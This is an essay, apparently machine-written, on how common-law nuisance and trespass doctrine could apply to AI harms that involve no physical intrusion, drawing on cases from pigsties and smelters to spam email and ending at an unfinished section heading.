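# Nuisance law as a model for AI harms that involve no physical intrusion

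## Nuisance, trespass and external costs

Nuisance law covers people who interfere with others' lives without touching them or entering their property. It is part of the common law, the rules that judges in England, the United States and other countries with English legal roots have developed by deciding disputes. Typical nuisances are smoke, stench and noise. Private nuisance protects people's use of their land, while public nuisance protects rights that a whole community holds, such as passage along a highway. Both are centuries old, and public nuisance is in frequent use again, with American states and school districts bringing claims against technology companies. This revival raises the question of whether tests that judges developed for pigsties and lime kilns can also sort the harms that artificial intelligence does to people who never chose to use it.

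### Costs that land on somebody else

A bar that plays loud music until three in the morning makes money for its owner and entertains its customers, but it also keeps the family upstairs awake without compensating them. Economists call the lost sleep an external cost, or externality, which is a cost of an activity that falls on people who neither chose the activity nor receive payment for it. Whoever causes an external cost has too little reason to stop. If the owner had to pay the family for every bad night, the music would probably end earlier.

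Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written at OpenAI, that AI companies face the same weak incentive. Their first example is Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. A buyer who worries about brakes can choose another make, which gives manufacturers some reason to be careful, but a pedestrian in the path of the car has no such power. Their AI example is facial recognition, which a customer can use to invade people's privacy or suppress their political speech. Safeguards against misuse cost the developer money, and they may never pay for themselves if no court or regulator holds the developer responsible. Askell and her co-authors concede that a company run purely for profit is an abstraction, a sort of worst case, since people inside companies often care what their products do.

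If the law's only rule for such cases were to keep off other people's property, it would cover very little of what AI does to bystanders, because very little of that involves anything entering their land. A delivery robot that drove across a flower bed would break the rule, but a camera on a public pavement that matched every passing face to a name would not, and neither would the bar's music. The rule would also miss everything that Askell and her co-authors list under "structural risks", which are harms that come from the way a technology reshapes its surroundings, without any accident or misuse. Their list includes joblessness and threats to political institutions.

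The law can't forbid every external cost. A good new bakery takes customers from the old one, and hardly anyone thinks the old baker should be able to shut it down. Effects that work only through prices, wages or customers' choices are called pecuniary externalities. The law needs a way to decide which external costs bystanders must put up with, and judges in nuisance cases have been working on that for more than four hundred years.

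### Trespass, private nuisance and public nuisance

Trespass to land, the simplest of the three wrongs, consists of entering another person's land, or sending something tangible onto it, without permission. It protects control over who and what comes in, and the person in possession of the land can sue. *On Being a Nuisance* (Goldberg 2024) sets out what that person must prove. The intruding thing must have some solidity and be visible to the naked eye, so trespass does not cover smells. The defendant must have meant to go where he went, so a driver who skids off an icy road into a garden is not a trespasser, but the defendant need not have known whose land it was. Trespass is quick to apply because the claimant need not prove damage and courts give little or no weight to any good purpose the entry served.

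Private nuisance is a substantial and unlawful interference with another's use and enjoyment of land. Here the claimant does have to prove harm, and it must be harm that an ordinary person in that place would find hard to tolerate. In Goldberg's illustration, one loud party that keeps the neighbours awake for a night is not a nuisance, but a party every week probably is. A sewage plant in Oregon was a nuisance because it made nearby yards unusable with flies and nauseating odours.

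A defendant who took care can still be liable in nuisance. A driver who drove sensibly wins an ordinary negligence case, but a homeowner who took every sensible precaution against vibrations from a basement workshop can lose a nuisance case, because the court asks whether what the neighbour has to endure is unreasonable.

In England, only someone with a property interest in the affected land or exclusive possession of it can sue for nuisance, as the barristers' chambers Parklane Plowden explains in *Nuisance after Fearn v Tate Gallery*. A tenant can therefore sue, but a visiting grandchild who breathes the same air cannot.

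Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. It may involve land, but the law protects a right that everyone in a community holds, as opposed to a large number of separate private rights. The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico quoted an example of the difference in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Pollution in a stream that merely deprives fifty or a hundred owners along the bank of their water is not, for that reason alone, a public nuisance. It becomes one if it closes a public bathing beach or kills the fish in a stream where anybody may fish.

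Governments bring most public nuisance cases, usually to make the defendant stop. English law at first treated public nuisance only as a crime, and judges did not let a private person sue over one until 1536. That person had to show a special injury, meaning harm different in kind from what the rest of the public suffered, and the requirement survives today. Someone who breaks a leg in a trench across the highway can sue, but someone who only has to take a longer route can't. Legislatures have added other conditions. New Mexico's 1963 statute, for example, covers only people who act "knowingly" and "without lawful authority", neither of which the state's judge-made version requires.

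### A pigsty in Norfolk

William Aldred owned a house in Harleston, Norfolk, beside a small orchard belonging to his neighbour Thomas Benton. Aldred alleged that in September 1608 Benton stacked wood in the orchard so high that it blocked the windows and door of Aldred's hall, and then built a pigsty so close that the household could not stay in the hall or parlour without danger of infection. Aldred put his loss at forty pounds. A jury found against Benton on both counts.

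Benton asked the judges to throw out the verdict, arguing that people need pigs for food and that nobody ought to have so delicate a nose that he cannot bear the smell of them. The judges refused in 1610. They reasoned that a house ought to offer a place to live, delight, light and wholesome air. The law gives a claim for the loss of any of these except delight, which includes a fine view.

The remark about views came from an older case about a house in York, whose seven windows had looked out over open ground for longer than anyone could remember. When a neighbour built in front of them, the occupier sued and won because he had lost his light and air. Chief Justice Wray added that the occupier could not have sued for the loss of the view, which was "a matter only of delight, and not of necessity", though he granted that a long view counts greatly in a house's favour.

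The smell of pigs was actionable although nothing solid had crossed the boundary, which already takes nuisance well beyond trespass. The case of the York windows goes further, because a wall that blocks light sends nothing across the boundary at all. The same wall also blocks the view, but Wray treated only the loss of light as actionable. He drew the line by what a person needs to live in a house. The long history of the windows mattered too, and a claim over a newly cut window would have been much weaker. The reasoning should encourage anyone hoping to apply nuisance law to AI, since the judges sorted harms by their importance to the victim at least as much as by the way they travelled.

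The judges rejected Benton's argument that pigs are useful. A lime kiln is "good and profitable", they observed, but its owner is still liable if the smoke makes the house next door impossible to live in. They supported this with a Latin maxim, *sic utere tuo ut alienum non laedas* (use what is yours so as not to injure what belongs to others). Lawyers have quoted it ever since, but Open Casebook's *Nuisance*, an American teaching text, calls it "intuitive, but unhelpful". Whether a factory's smoke injures something that belongs to a homeowner depends on whether owning the factory includes a right to emit smoke or owning the home includes a right to clean air. The maxim helps only if somebody has already settled which right exists, and this is what the parties are disputing.

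### How a test grows

Judges, rather than legislatures, developed nuisance law as part of the common law, which The ALI Adviser says they develop "in the course of deciding specific cases". A court decides one dispute and gives a reason. When a new kind of dispute arises, the next court asks whether the old reason covers it, and may extend or replace that reason.

In 1997 the House of Lords rejected a nuisance claim by several hundred people who said the tower at Canary Wharf in London had ruined their television reception. It compared their loss to the loss of a view, which nuisance law does not protect. Then in 2023 the UK Supreme Court, in *Fearn & others v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery*, held an art museum liable because visitors to its viewing platform stared all day into the glass-walled flats opposite. The majority had to explain why the earlier claims had failed. According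 to an essay on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2024), Lord Leggatt treated both Aldred's view and the television signals as cases about the freedom to build, and saw no limit in principle on what can be a nuisance.

The old results therefore survived for a new reason, and which reason we accept matters a good deal when we apply them to a new technology. If Aldred could not have sued over a view because the law ignores mere delight, many complaints about AI fail immediately. If he could not have sued because people must be free to put up buildings, the old rule barely applies to software.

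Each US state has its own common law, so this process runs separately in fifty states. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, publishes the Restatements to try to keep the resulting law intelligible. They summarise the case law, field by field, in numbered sections with comments. The American Law Institute (2025) says they state the law as it is now or as a court "might appropriately" state it, and the second option gives the drafters some room to improve on the existing case law. The Institute's Council and its membership must both approve a text before it becomes the Institute's position.

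Restatements do not bind courts, but law students learn to regard them as "highly persuasive", according to *Relying on Restatements* (Balganesh, 2022). Courts in every American jurisdiction cite them routinely, and the American Law Institute had counted more than 210,000 citations by July 2019. The most important Restatement for nuisance is the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, whose nuisance sections date from 1979. The definition of public nuisance given above uses its wording.

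Still, nobody should read these definitions as if they were statutes. Goldberg makes the point with the Restatement's definition of assault, which covers anyone who intentionally makes another person expect an imminent harmful contact. Suppose a hiker sees rocks tumbling towards a stranger and shouts "Look out!" Taken literally, the definition makes him liable for assault because he intentionally made her expect to be hit, but no sensible judge would agree. The same caution applies to a phrase as loose as "unreasonable interference".

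### From land to AI

AI can affect bystanders without physical intrusion through three channels. The first is markets. A translator loses half her clients to a program that does passable work for almost nothing, though she never used the program or agreed to compete with it. The second is information. A schoolboy uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, and the picture spreads through the school. The third is shared resources. Suppose chatbots make small claims so easy to file that filings triple. A plumber with a real unpaid bill then waits a year for a hearing, because all claimants draw on the court's time, which nobody owns. A single product can affect people through more than one channel, and the legal answer may differ for each.

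Private nuisance does not apply directly to any of these people because it protects land, and the translator's land, for example, is unaffected. Goldberg gives an example that closely resembles some complaints about chatbots. Ursula wrongfully goads Phoebe into gambling away her money, and Phoebe loses her home and has to live in her car. Ursula has, in a sense, interfered with Phoebe's enjoyment of her house, but Phoebe has no claim in nuisance. Using private nuisance for AI therefore means arguing by analogy. Anyone who does so borrows its way of deciding how much a neighbour must tolerate, and then has to explain what takes the place of the land.

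Public nuisance needs less adaptation than private nuisance to cover these harms, because in many US states the claimant does not have to show any link to land. According to a comment in the Restatement, a public nuisance does not necessarily involve interference with the use of land. The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico relied on that comment in August 2026, when it held that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. It also cited a 1940 New Mexico decision that treated as a public nuisance an unskilled person practising medicine, whose bad advice endangered a whole community wherever he gave it.

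Lawyers had already tried public nuisance claims against many other industries. The law professor Leslie Kendrick counts more than three thousand opioid lawsuits built on public nuisance, and says it provided the framework for the suits that drove tobacco companies to settle with the states for $246 billion. She also counts hundreds of actions in other fields, most of which failed. Seattle's public schools sued social media companies on the same theory in January 2023.

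Whether nuisance law covers harms from what people see on a screen is disputed. Goldberg argues that private and public nuisance both concern access to physical spaces or resources, which would rule out many such claims. He also reports that state high courts have tended to be sceptical of the recent wave of public nuisance suits, while some lower courts have been more receptive. The New Mexico ruling came from a trial court, and Meta has said it will appeal, as ABC News reported in *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

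## Which effects count when nothing tangible crosses the line

Most of what AI does to bystanders reaches them as text, sound or a signal on a wire. Courts dealt with invisible effects long before AI, starting with solid particles too small to see, such as those in the fumes from a metal works. Traditionally, whether the landowner had to prove harm depended on whether the court called the fumes a trespass or a nuisance. Between 1959 and 1999, three American courts disagreed about the label but differed much less on what proof they required.

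### Particles too small to see

The Reynolds Metals Company ran an aluminium plant near Troutdale, Oregon, that gave off about 800 pounds of fluorides a day. Some settled on the Martins' land and made it unfit for cattle, and the trial judge put their loss at $91,500. The company argued that this was at most a nuisance, because a trespass required a direct physical entry. In Oregon the Martins could recover losses going back six years for a trespass but only two for a nuisance.

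In *Martin et ux v. Reynolds Metals Co* (1959), Justice O'Connell of the Supreme Court of Oregon upheld the whole award. Other courts had already treated shotgun pellets, drops of molten lead and spray from a theatre's cooling tower as trespasses, so he saw no clear size below which an object should stop counting. Courts had also allowed claims over blasting that cracked a house merely by shaking the air. O'Connell cited E = mc² and proposed that judges look at the force of an intrusion instead of its size, which would allow energy alone to count as a trespass.

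That seems to make anyone whose porch lamp shines onto a neighbour's land a trespasser, and O'Connell recognised the problem. His court had earlier rejected a drive-in cinema's complaint that a neighbour's floodlights shone on its screen. He explained that the law did not protect such a sensitive use of land against an ordinary use next door, though a neighbour who deliberately aimed a beam at the screen might well have lost. Light from a candle would be too slight to count. He conceded that this involved some weighing, and that trespass and nuisance here "come very close to merging". Oregon's courts have kept to his approach, and in *Ream v. Keen* they treated drifting smoke as a trespass.

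Michael and Marie Bradley owned land on Vashon Island, four miles north of a copper smelter near Tacoma. The wind carried arsenic and cadmium onto their land in particles that nobody could see, smell or feel, and they had no proof of any damage. The company said it had never meant to trespass. In *Bradley v. American Smelting and Refining Co* (1985), the Supreme Court of Washington answered that the company had known since 1905 that the wind sometimes blew toward the island, and that the law treats people as intending a result when they act knowing it is practically certain. The court quoted a textbook's example of a man who fires into a dense crowd while praying that he will hit no one.

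The judges agreed with Oregon's courts that invisible particles could be a trespass, but they added two conditions. The particles must accumulate on the land, and the owner must prove "actual and substantial damages". Particles that soon blow away fall under nuisance law instead. The judges feared that without the second condition, "every landowner within a hundred miles of a manufacturing plant" would sue.

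The Bradleys won the argument about trespass but could not meet that requirement. Their garden soil contained 53 parts per million of arsenic and 1.7 of cadmium, both above normal background levels, but the company's experts saw no danger in that and the Bradleys offered no evidence of any. A federal judge in the Western District of Washington dismissed the case, *Bradley v. American Smelting & Refining Co.* (1986). The judge also found no evidence for the couple's claim that their land had lost value, and added that a fall in price can only measure an injury that the owner has proved in some other way.

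The Michigan Court of Appeals, by contrast, treated mine dust as a matter for nuisance rather than trespass in *Adams v. Cleveland-Cliffs Iron Co* (1999). The Empire Mine blasted rock about three times a week beside the village of Palmer, where the dust turned the snow grey or black. A month's dust was thinner than a sheet of paper but four times what settled on surrounding communities. A jury could not agree on whether this was a nuisance, but it awarded 52 residents $599,199 for trespass. The court overturned the award and sent the residents back to argue nuisance.

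The Michigan judges worried that the newer cases would weaken ordinary trespass. If someone parks a lorry on your field, you should not have to show that it did any harm, or listen to arguments about how useful the haulage business is. Courts that treated dust as a trespass had found that they needed to require proof of damage to limit the number of claims, and that led them towards weighing the damage against the value of the factory. The Michigan judges feared that the owner of the field would also have to prove damage and have it weighed against the usefulness of the business. They therefore kept trespass for tangible objects and left dust, noise and vibration to nuisance, even when the noise was strong enough to bring down walls.

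Michigan's answer is tidier, but the label makes little difference for our purposes, because owners in both Washington and Michigan have to prove real harm from an invisible invasion. Even O'Connell would have thrown out the trifling cases. The requirement makes sense because a right to stop light, sound and exhaust without proof of harm would let almost anybody sue almost anybody else. Everyone produces them all day and they spread everywhere, whereas a lorry left in a field is unusual and its driver can easily avoid leaving it there.

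### Why the boundary matters

Two law professors have explained the divide between trespass and nuisance by how much work it takes to apply each rule. One of them, Merrill (1985), in *Trespass, Nuisance, and the Costs of Determining Property Rights*, starts from how easily a court can decide who has which right. Trespass is the easier rule to apply because the judge mostly needs to know whether something entered without permission. In a nuisance case, the judge has to hear evidence of substantial harm, usually weighs the harms of the intrusion against its benefits, and may then award money instead of ordering the intrusion to stop.

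Merrill argues that the law tends towards a rule that is simple to apply where people can easily bargain with each other. A woman who wants to keep her boat in your yard can offer you rent, so the court only has to say that the yard is yours. A factory whose smoke drifts over two thousand homes can't make a deal with each of them, and a strict right to exclude would let any one household hold out for a huge payment, so the judge needs discretion to impose a compromise.

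Smith, in *Exclusion and Property Rules in the Law of Nuisance* (2004), looks at how much information people need to obey a rule. A passer-by who sees a fence knows enough to keep out without learning how the owner uses the land. Smith calls this strategy exclusion and contrasts it with governance, which sets rules for particular uses, such as a ban on drilling after ten at night. Governance rules fit the situation better but take more effort to write, learn and enforce. He sees nuisance law as largely exclusion with some governance added, and thinks this is why judges keep asking who sent what onto whose land, despite repeated calls for more balancing.

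Both theories suggest that AI harms will take courts a lot of work to judge. A chatbot's false answer crosses no physical boundary that its developer could watch for in advance, and the developer cannot bargain beforehand with everyone the answer might hurt. If Merrill is right, we should expect courts to use a slow, discretionary test for these harms. Smith's theory implies that the lack of a boundary will make their work much harder.

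Scholars also disagree about whether private nuisance requires something to cross the boundary, and each view has some support in the decided cases. By Goldberg's account, Richard Epstein would require a physical invasion, though gas or sound waves would qualify. Donal Nolan and others think any sufficiently bad effect on the usefulness of land counts. Smith takes a position between them, treating physical invasions as the core of nuisance and other interferences as peripheral. Goldberg himself prefers the looser idea of an intrusion, meaning a condition that forces itself on people in their homes and is oppressive or severely discomfiting.

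### Signals and fields

In 1965 an English judge held that electrical interference with television was not a nuisance, because watching it was mere recreation. Lord Goff was more sympathetic in the House of Lords' *Hunter and Others v. Canary Wharf Ltd* (1997), in which residents blamed the Canary Wharf tower for their bad television reception. He observed that people were said to watch television for an average of 24 hours a week, and that for the lonely and bedridden it was much more than entertainment. He also noted that a Canadian court had been willing to protect television reception in *Nor-Video Services v. Ontario Hydro* (1978), where an electricity company's equipment had disturbed the signals of a cable television business.

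Hunter lost anyway, because the tower only blocked the BBC's signals and sent nothing into her home. Lord Goff thought that a nuisance would generally come from "something emanating from the defendant's land", such as noise or fumes, and that a landowner is generally free to build. He found the same result in Germany, where a family had lost reception of some television programmes when the town built a nine-storey hospital nearby. The difference between blocking something and sending it onto a neighbour's land can be small. In New Zealand, a glass veranda roof was on its face a nuisance because it threw a dazzling glare into the buildings opposite, although it only redirected sunlight.

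In January 1980, a travel agency in Shenandoah, Iowa, installed a Honeywell computer two doors away from John Pearson's television shop. The picture on two of the town's three channels soon became so bad that his customers complained. The computer was leaking radiation, though Honeywell's technicians found that it was working exactly as designed. One of Honeywell's engineers later admitted that the company could have built a computer that didn't leak but had thought it not worth the cost. Pearson testified that a supervisor told him he could move if he didn't like it. The jury awarded him $71,000 for his losses and another $150,000 to punish the companies.

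In *Page County Appliance Center, Inc. v. Honeywell, Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court of Iowa ordered a new trial but held that the nuisance claim was a proper one for a jury. The defence had compared Pearson's display televisions to the screens of drive-in cinemas, whose owners usually lose nuisance cases because their use of land is unusually sensitive. The court rejected the comparison because almost every home had a television. It also refused to excuse Honeywell, or the company that owned and leased out the computer, just because the computer was in somebody else's office. A jury could find that both companies had played a substantial part in causing the interference.

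This is probably the most useful of the older cases for anyone with a complaint about AI. A distant manufacturer made a design choice to save money, the product worked as intended, and a stranger suffered from something he could not see. The case is also a warning, because the judges threw out Pearson's second claim, for interference with his business, since neither company had set out to ruin him. The same lost sales could still support his claim in nuisance.

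Emission alone is not enough, however. In *San Diego Gas & Electric v. Superior Court* (1996), a family complained that magnetic fields from power lines beside their house had destroyed its value. The Supreme Court of California held that an intangible intrusion is a trespass only if it physically damages the property, and a lower price is not physical damage. The nuisance claim also failed, because a jury would have had to find the family's fear of the fields reasonable, which would have contradicted the state's utility regulator. Dairy farmers in Iowa won a nuisance award over electric current that had leaked from a gas company's equipment. According to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Iowa Supreme Court Upholds $4.75 Million Nuisance Award in Dairy Stray Voltage*, $3 million of the award was for economic losses, and the farmers did not have to show that the company had been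 careless.

### Blocking a benefit

In the 1950s the Fontainebleau Hotel in Miami Beach began a fourteen-storey extension that would shade the pool of its rival, the Eden Roc, on winter afternoons. The Eden Roc said the motive was partly malicious. A Florida appeal court let the building go ahead in 1959, in *Fontainebleau Hotel Corp. v. Forty-Five Twenty-Five, Inc.* The court reasoned that the old maxim against injuring another's property protects only legal rights, and that nobody has a right to sunlight that arrives across a neighbour's land. It also held that because the extension was useful, it did not matter if it was built partly out of spite.

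But Goldberg reports that in the United States, someone who puts up a fence out of spite, just to darken the house next door, is liable in nuisance, though the fence sends nothing across the boundary either. He suggests that malice can turn an effect people would otherwise have to accept into an intrusion.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin went further in *Prah v. Maretti* (1982). Glenn Prah heated his house with solar panels, and his neighbour Richard Maretti planned a house that would shade them. The majority thought the reasons for the old rule no longer held. Judges had adopted it when landowners were much freer to build, sunlight was mostly a matter of comfort, and the country wanted as much building as possible. By 1982 zoning limited what people could build, and sunlight had become a source of energy. The court did not decide that Prah should win, but sent the case back for a trial on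 whether Maretti's plan was unreasonable. Other courts have mostly declined to follow the decision.

Their reluctance is understandable. If blocking a benefit were enough, the first person to depend on something could stop everybody else from changing the conditions that supplied it. Prah's panels would in effect have given him a veto over a neighbouring plot he had never bought. Still, Wisconsin's judges had a point when they said that the value of a benefit can change. The judges in Hunter said that television no longer counted as trivial, and a court could plausibly say the same about an internet connection.

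### Offence and fear

An English court held in *Thompson-Schwab v. Costaki* (1956) that the sight of prostitutes and their clients coming and going next door could be a nuisance, even though nothing but the view reached the neighbours. Lord Goff accepted the decision in 1997 but said such cases must be rare. Goldberg discusses a similar Oregon case at length. A couple named Mark owned a house inside a state wildlife area, where the managers had allowed nude sunbathing on certain beaches. From their own property, the couple regularly saw strangers having sex. An appeal court held in 1999 that the couple's allegations amounted to a private nuisance, and they later won an order against the state.

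American courts refuse to do the same for a yard full of wrecked cars. Goldberg argues that people who live with the first kind of sight start using the back door and keeping guests out of certain rooms, while hardly anyone does this to avoid looking at wrecked cars. He admits that the line is partly a moral judgment and that a community of aesthetes might draw it elsewhere. Under his test, a judge can still look for evidence of what the neighbours had to stop doing.

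Watching is harder to classify because the watcher sends nothing onto the property but takes something from it. In 1937 Australia's highest court rejected a claim by a racecourse that lost business after its neighbour let a radio station broadcast the races from a platform on his roof. The residents opposite the Tate's viewing platform won their claim in 2023. Goldberg would reconcile the two cases by saying that the racecourse objected to somebody profiting from its efforts without paying, whereas the residents had crowds watching them in their homes. An AI developer who gathers what anyone can see from the road looks more like the radio station.

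Courts treat nuisance claims based on fear more strictly than those based on disgust. In *Adkins v. Thomas Solvent* (1992), as the Michigan Court of Appeals describes it, landowners complained that their property had lost value because the public believed a chemical company had contaminated their groundwater. They conceded that the company had not harmed their water. The Michigan Supreme Court held that an unfounded fear is not a significant interference with the use of land, even when it lowers prices. The federal district court for the Western District of Washington rejected the Bradleys' nuisance claim for similar reasons. They said that worry about arsenic spoiled their enjoyment of their home, but they had no physical symptoms and no evidence of a health risk.

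### Unwanted email

These arguments also arose over computers, but under trespass to chattels, the tort of meddling with someone's movable property. Unlike trespass to land, this tort has always required some harm. In an example from the American Restatement, a child who climbs on a neighbour's dog and pulls its ears is not liable if the dog is unhurt. In the late 1990s American courts began applying the tort to bulk email. The internet provider CompuServe won an early case against a company whose advertisements were taking up its storage and processing power.

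Ken Hamidi, a former engineer at the chip maker Intel, sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees over nearly two years. He did not breach any security barrier, and he took people off his list when they asked. Intel told him to stop and then sued. It could not show any damage to its computers, so it pointed to the time its staff had spent reading, discussing and trying to block his messages. The Supreme Court of California ruled against Intel by four votes to three in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003).

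Justice Werdegar reasoned that the emails had neither damaged Intel's system nor impaired its working. Intel objected to their content, and time lost over a message's content is no more an injury to the computer than distress at a nasty letter is an injury to the letterbox. She added that Intel's claim would have failed even if the court had treated its servers as land, because California had already decided in the power-line case that an intangible intrusion on land is a trespass only if it causes physical damage. She left room for claims against senders whose volume of email slows a system down.

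Dan Burk, a law professor, had criticized the earlier email cases in *The Trouble with Trespass* (2000). Every email and every visit to a web page uses a tiny amount of a computer's capacity. If that was enough harm to sue over, he argued, the owner of a server could exclude anyone for any reason, and judges had in effect given movable property the protection of land without admitting it. He thought a form of nuisance would suit networks better, because a court could weigh the burden of unwanted traffic against the value of an open internet.

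Adam Mossoff argued for nuisance on different grounds in *Spam: Oy, What a Nuisance!* (2004). He said that spam usually leaves the machines unharmed but interferes with people's use of their property, which nuisance law protects. Businesses run their computers in buildings, and judges had already treated repeated harassing telephone calls as a nuisance to the people in a house, so Mossoff saw no need to invent a tort for the internet. His version stays closer to existing law than Burk's, but it depends more on the computers being in a building.

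Epstein took the opposite approach in a brief to the court in *Hamidi*, arguing that judges should protect servers as strictly as they protect land. He returned to the case in the Journal of Law, Economics & Policy's symposium *Property Rights on the Frontier* (2005). He predicted that most owners would leave their systems open because they gain from doing so, and that anyone they shut out could negotiate for access. This is close to Merrill's case for a rule that is simple to apply where bargains are easy. The argument is persuasive for two companies that know each other, but much less so for a search engine that visits millions of sites.

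Nuisance is also poorly suited to spam in practice, because a sender can change names overnight, while a court that has to weigh harms and benefits may need years. Another difficulty is that private nuisance protects land. The UK Supreme Court counts buildings and other things physically attached to the earth as part of the land, so a server bolted to the floor might just qualify, but private nuisance would not protect a woman reading spam on her phone on a train.

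Nuisance law might not have helped Intel either. Six emails over two years are hardly a substantial interference, and a judge weighing the emails' value would have had to decide how valuable it is to criticize an employer. Many complaints about chatbots and social media also concern what the words say, so judges weighing them would likewise have to put a value on speech.

### Three AI effects

The cases support a rough rule that people who emit something may be liable if it does proven harm, however small or invisible it is. People usually aren't liable for merely withholding or blocking a benefit, unless they acted from pure spite or the other side already had a right to it. Finding something offensive is not enough for liability unless it confronts people so strongly that they have to change how they live.

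Suppose an AI agent telephones a small medical clinic 400 times a day to look for cancelled appointments on behalf of its subscribers, and patients can no longer get through. The calls are an emission, and the clinic can prove the harm from its call records. An ordinary telephone line is no more delicate than Pearson's televisions, and under the Supreme Court of Iowa's reasoning the company that designed the agent could be liable along with the subscribers. The calls might satisfy even Justice Werdegar's test because they stop the phone system from working, whereas two calls a week would only annoy the clinic.

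The owner of a gardening website has a weaker case if she loses most of her visitors because a search engine starts answering their questions with its own AI summaries. The search engine has stopped passing on a benefit, as the Canary Wharf tower did, rather than sending her site anything harmful, and she never had a right to those readers. *Prah v. Maretti* is her best precedent, because she can say that she built her business around a flow of visitors just as Prah built his house around the sun. But readers, unlike sunlight, choose where to go. Her case would be stronger if she could show that the company had cut her off purely to punish her for criticising it.

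An illustrator who cannot bear the AI-generated posters in the café across the street has no claim, because her objection, like the one to the wrecked cars, is only to how something looks. A neighbour who fears that a nearby laboratory's next model will help someone make a dangerous virus has a more serious complaint, but sincere fear would not be enough for a court that followed *Adkins*. She would need evidence that the danger is real, which the Bradleys never produced.

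## How courts tell unlawful interference from tolerable interference

Even though noise or staring can be a nuisance, a court still has to decide whether the particular interference is more than the neighbour must bear. English judges consider how bad the interference is, where it happens, how sensitive the claimant is, what the defendant was doing and why, and sometimes who arrived first. American judges consider most of the same things. But the UK Supreme Court now judges the defendant's activity by whether it is ordinary, while many American courts judge it by whether its benefits outweigh the harm it does.

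### What an ordinary person would put up with

Courts first dismiss trivial complaints. In England, an interference must be substantial by the standards of an ordinary person. Section 821F of the Restatement similarly requires "significant harm" of a kind that a normal person would suffer. In a Wisconsin jury instruction published by the State Law Library, this means "more than slight inconvenience or petty annoyance". Timing and duration matter a great deal, so people have to accept an hour of drilling on a Tuesday afternoon but not an hour of it at two every morning.

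Judges measure harm by its effect on an ordinary person because private nuisance protects the usefulness of land, whoever lives there. Noise from an all-night bottling plant makes a bedroom less useful for sleeping, even if the present occupant is deaf.

Jurors can apply this standard to noise because all of them have lain awake at some time. They would have less experience to draw on if a shopkeeper complained that AI sales agents rang him thirty times a day in voices he could not tell from a customer's. Some jurors would never have had such a call, while others might have had so many that they no longer answer the phone and no longer notice the loss.

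### Belgrave Square and Bermondsey

Fumes from a copper smelter damaged trees on William Tipping's estate near St Helens, a Lancashire factory town. The company argued that the whole district was smoky. In *St Helen's Smelting Co v Tipping* (1865), Lord Westbury distinguished discomfort from damage to property. People who live in a town must tolerate a fair amount of discomfort from the local trade it depends on, but smoke in the surrounding area does not entitle a smelter to damage a neighbour's trees. Most AI harms that involve no physical intrusion would count as discomfort under this distinction, so the character of the place would affect whether they were unlawful.

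In *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), a London confectioner had been pounding ingredients in large mortars for more than twenty years when the doctor next door built a consulting room against the shared wall. The noise prevented the doctor from listening to his patients' chests. Lord Justice Thesiger said that a nuisance in Belgrave Square, where the rich lived, would not necessarily be one in Bermondsey, where people tanned leather. The doctor won because the neighbourhood was mostly professional people's homes.

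Few places are now that uniform. *The Unfinished Architecture of Private Nuisance* (Chen, 2026) traces how the UK Supreme Court tried to update the rule in *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014), a dispute about noise from a motor-racing stadium. A single stadium may define the character of a district. Lord Neuberger said that judges should ignore unlawful activities when they describe a neighbourhood, but he was unclear about which ones. For instance, he counted building or trading without planning permission as unlawful, although in England it becomes an offence only if the planning authority issues an enforcement notice and the owner ignores it.

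An AI service has no physical neighbourhood, so a court would have to choose a substitute. Users of a gaming server expect insults that would be intolerable in a forum for bereaved parents, so a bot that is acceptable on the server may be a nuisance in the forum. A harder case arises if most companies that copy web pages ignore the site owners' terms, because a court would have to decide whether that practice is part of the web's normal character. Lord Neuberger's approach suggests that widespread rule-breaking should not count, but it would leave plenty of room to argue about which rules matter.

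### Delicate trades and nervous neighbours

In *Robinson v Kilvert* (1889), heat from a cellar damaged a stock of paper on the floor above. The heat would not have troubled an ordinary business, and the court held that a man with an "exceptionally delicate trade" could not hold his neighbour liable for damage that resulted from its delicacy. The Massachusetts case *Rogers v. Elliott* (1888) applied the same idea to people. A man recovering from sunstroke suffered convulsions whenever the church bell across the street rang. The priest knew this and refused to stop ringing it, but the man still lost because the bell did not harm ordinary people. The judges feared that nobody could safely run a business if his liability depended on the health of whoever lived nearby.

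*Overlooking Uncommon Buildings* (Ortega, 2024) uses *McKinnon Industries v Walker* (1951) to illustrate a limit to this rule. If fumes would harm ordinary plants, a grower who has proved a nuisance can also recover for damage to his delicate orchids.

The reasoning in *Rogers* applies less well to a chatbot than to a bell. A bell sounds the same to everyone in earshot, so sparing one sick man means silencing it for the whole parish. A chatbot talks with each user separately, and the conversation may contain plain evidence that the user is ill. Its developer could often protect a fragile user without changing much for anyone else. That removes much of the reason for ignoring fragility. A court would still need some idea of how a normal person responds to months of daily conversation with a machine.

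### Give and take

The English rule about ordinary uses comes from *Bamford v Turnley* (1862), in which a landowner burned bricks close to his neighbour's house. Baron Bramwell asked why the neighbour could sue over this when nobody could sue over burning weeds, emptying a cesspool or repairing a house. He answered that people may do what is necessary for "the common and ordinary use and occupation of land and houses", provided it is "conveniently done", which later judges have taken to mean with proper consideration for the neighbours. Neighbours who occasionally annoy each other with bonfires suffer only a little, and both are better off free to light them. Bramwell called this a rule of "give and take, live and let live". Burning bricks was not an ordinary use of this kind, and the brickmaker lost.

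Bramwell also rejected the argument that the public needs bricks. If the bricks are worth more than the harm they cause, the brickmaker can pay the neighbour and still profit. If he can't, making them there does the public no good. Bramwell was describing what economists would, decades later, call external costs.

In 1999 the House of Lords applied Bramwell's rule to a claim by London council tenants who could hear almost everything their neighbours did because their flats had no sound insulation. The tenants lost because their neighbours were only living normally.

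Bramwell's rule of give and take depends on people being in roughly the same position. If two small firms both use AI assistants that send too many emails, each annoys the other and neither has much to complain about. A company whose software telephones ten thousand clinics a day is in a different position, because no clinic will ever do the same to the company. On this reasoning, the rule gives a large AI developer little protection, even if its conduct has become routine among large AI developers.

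### Guns beside a fox farm

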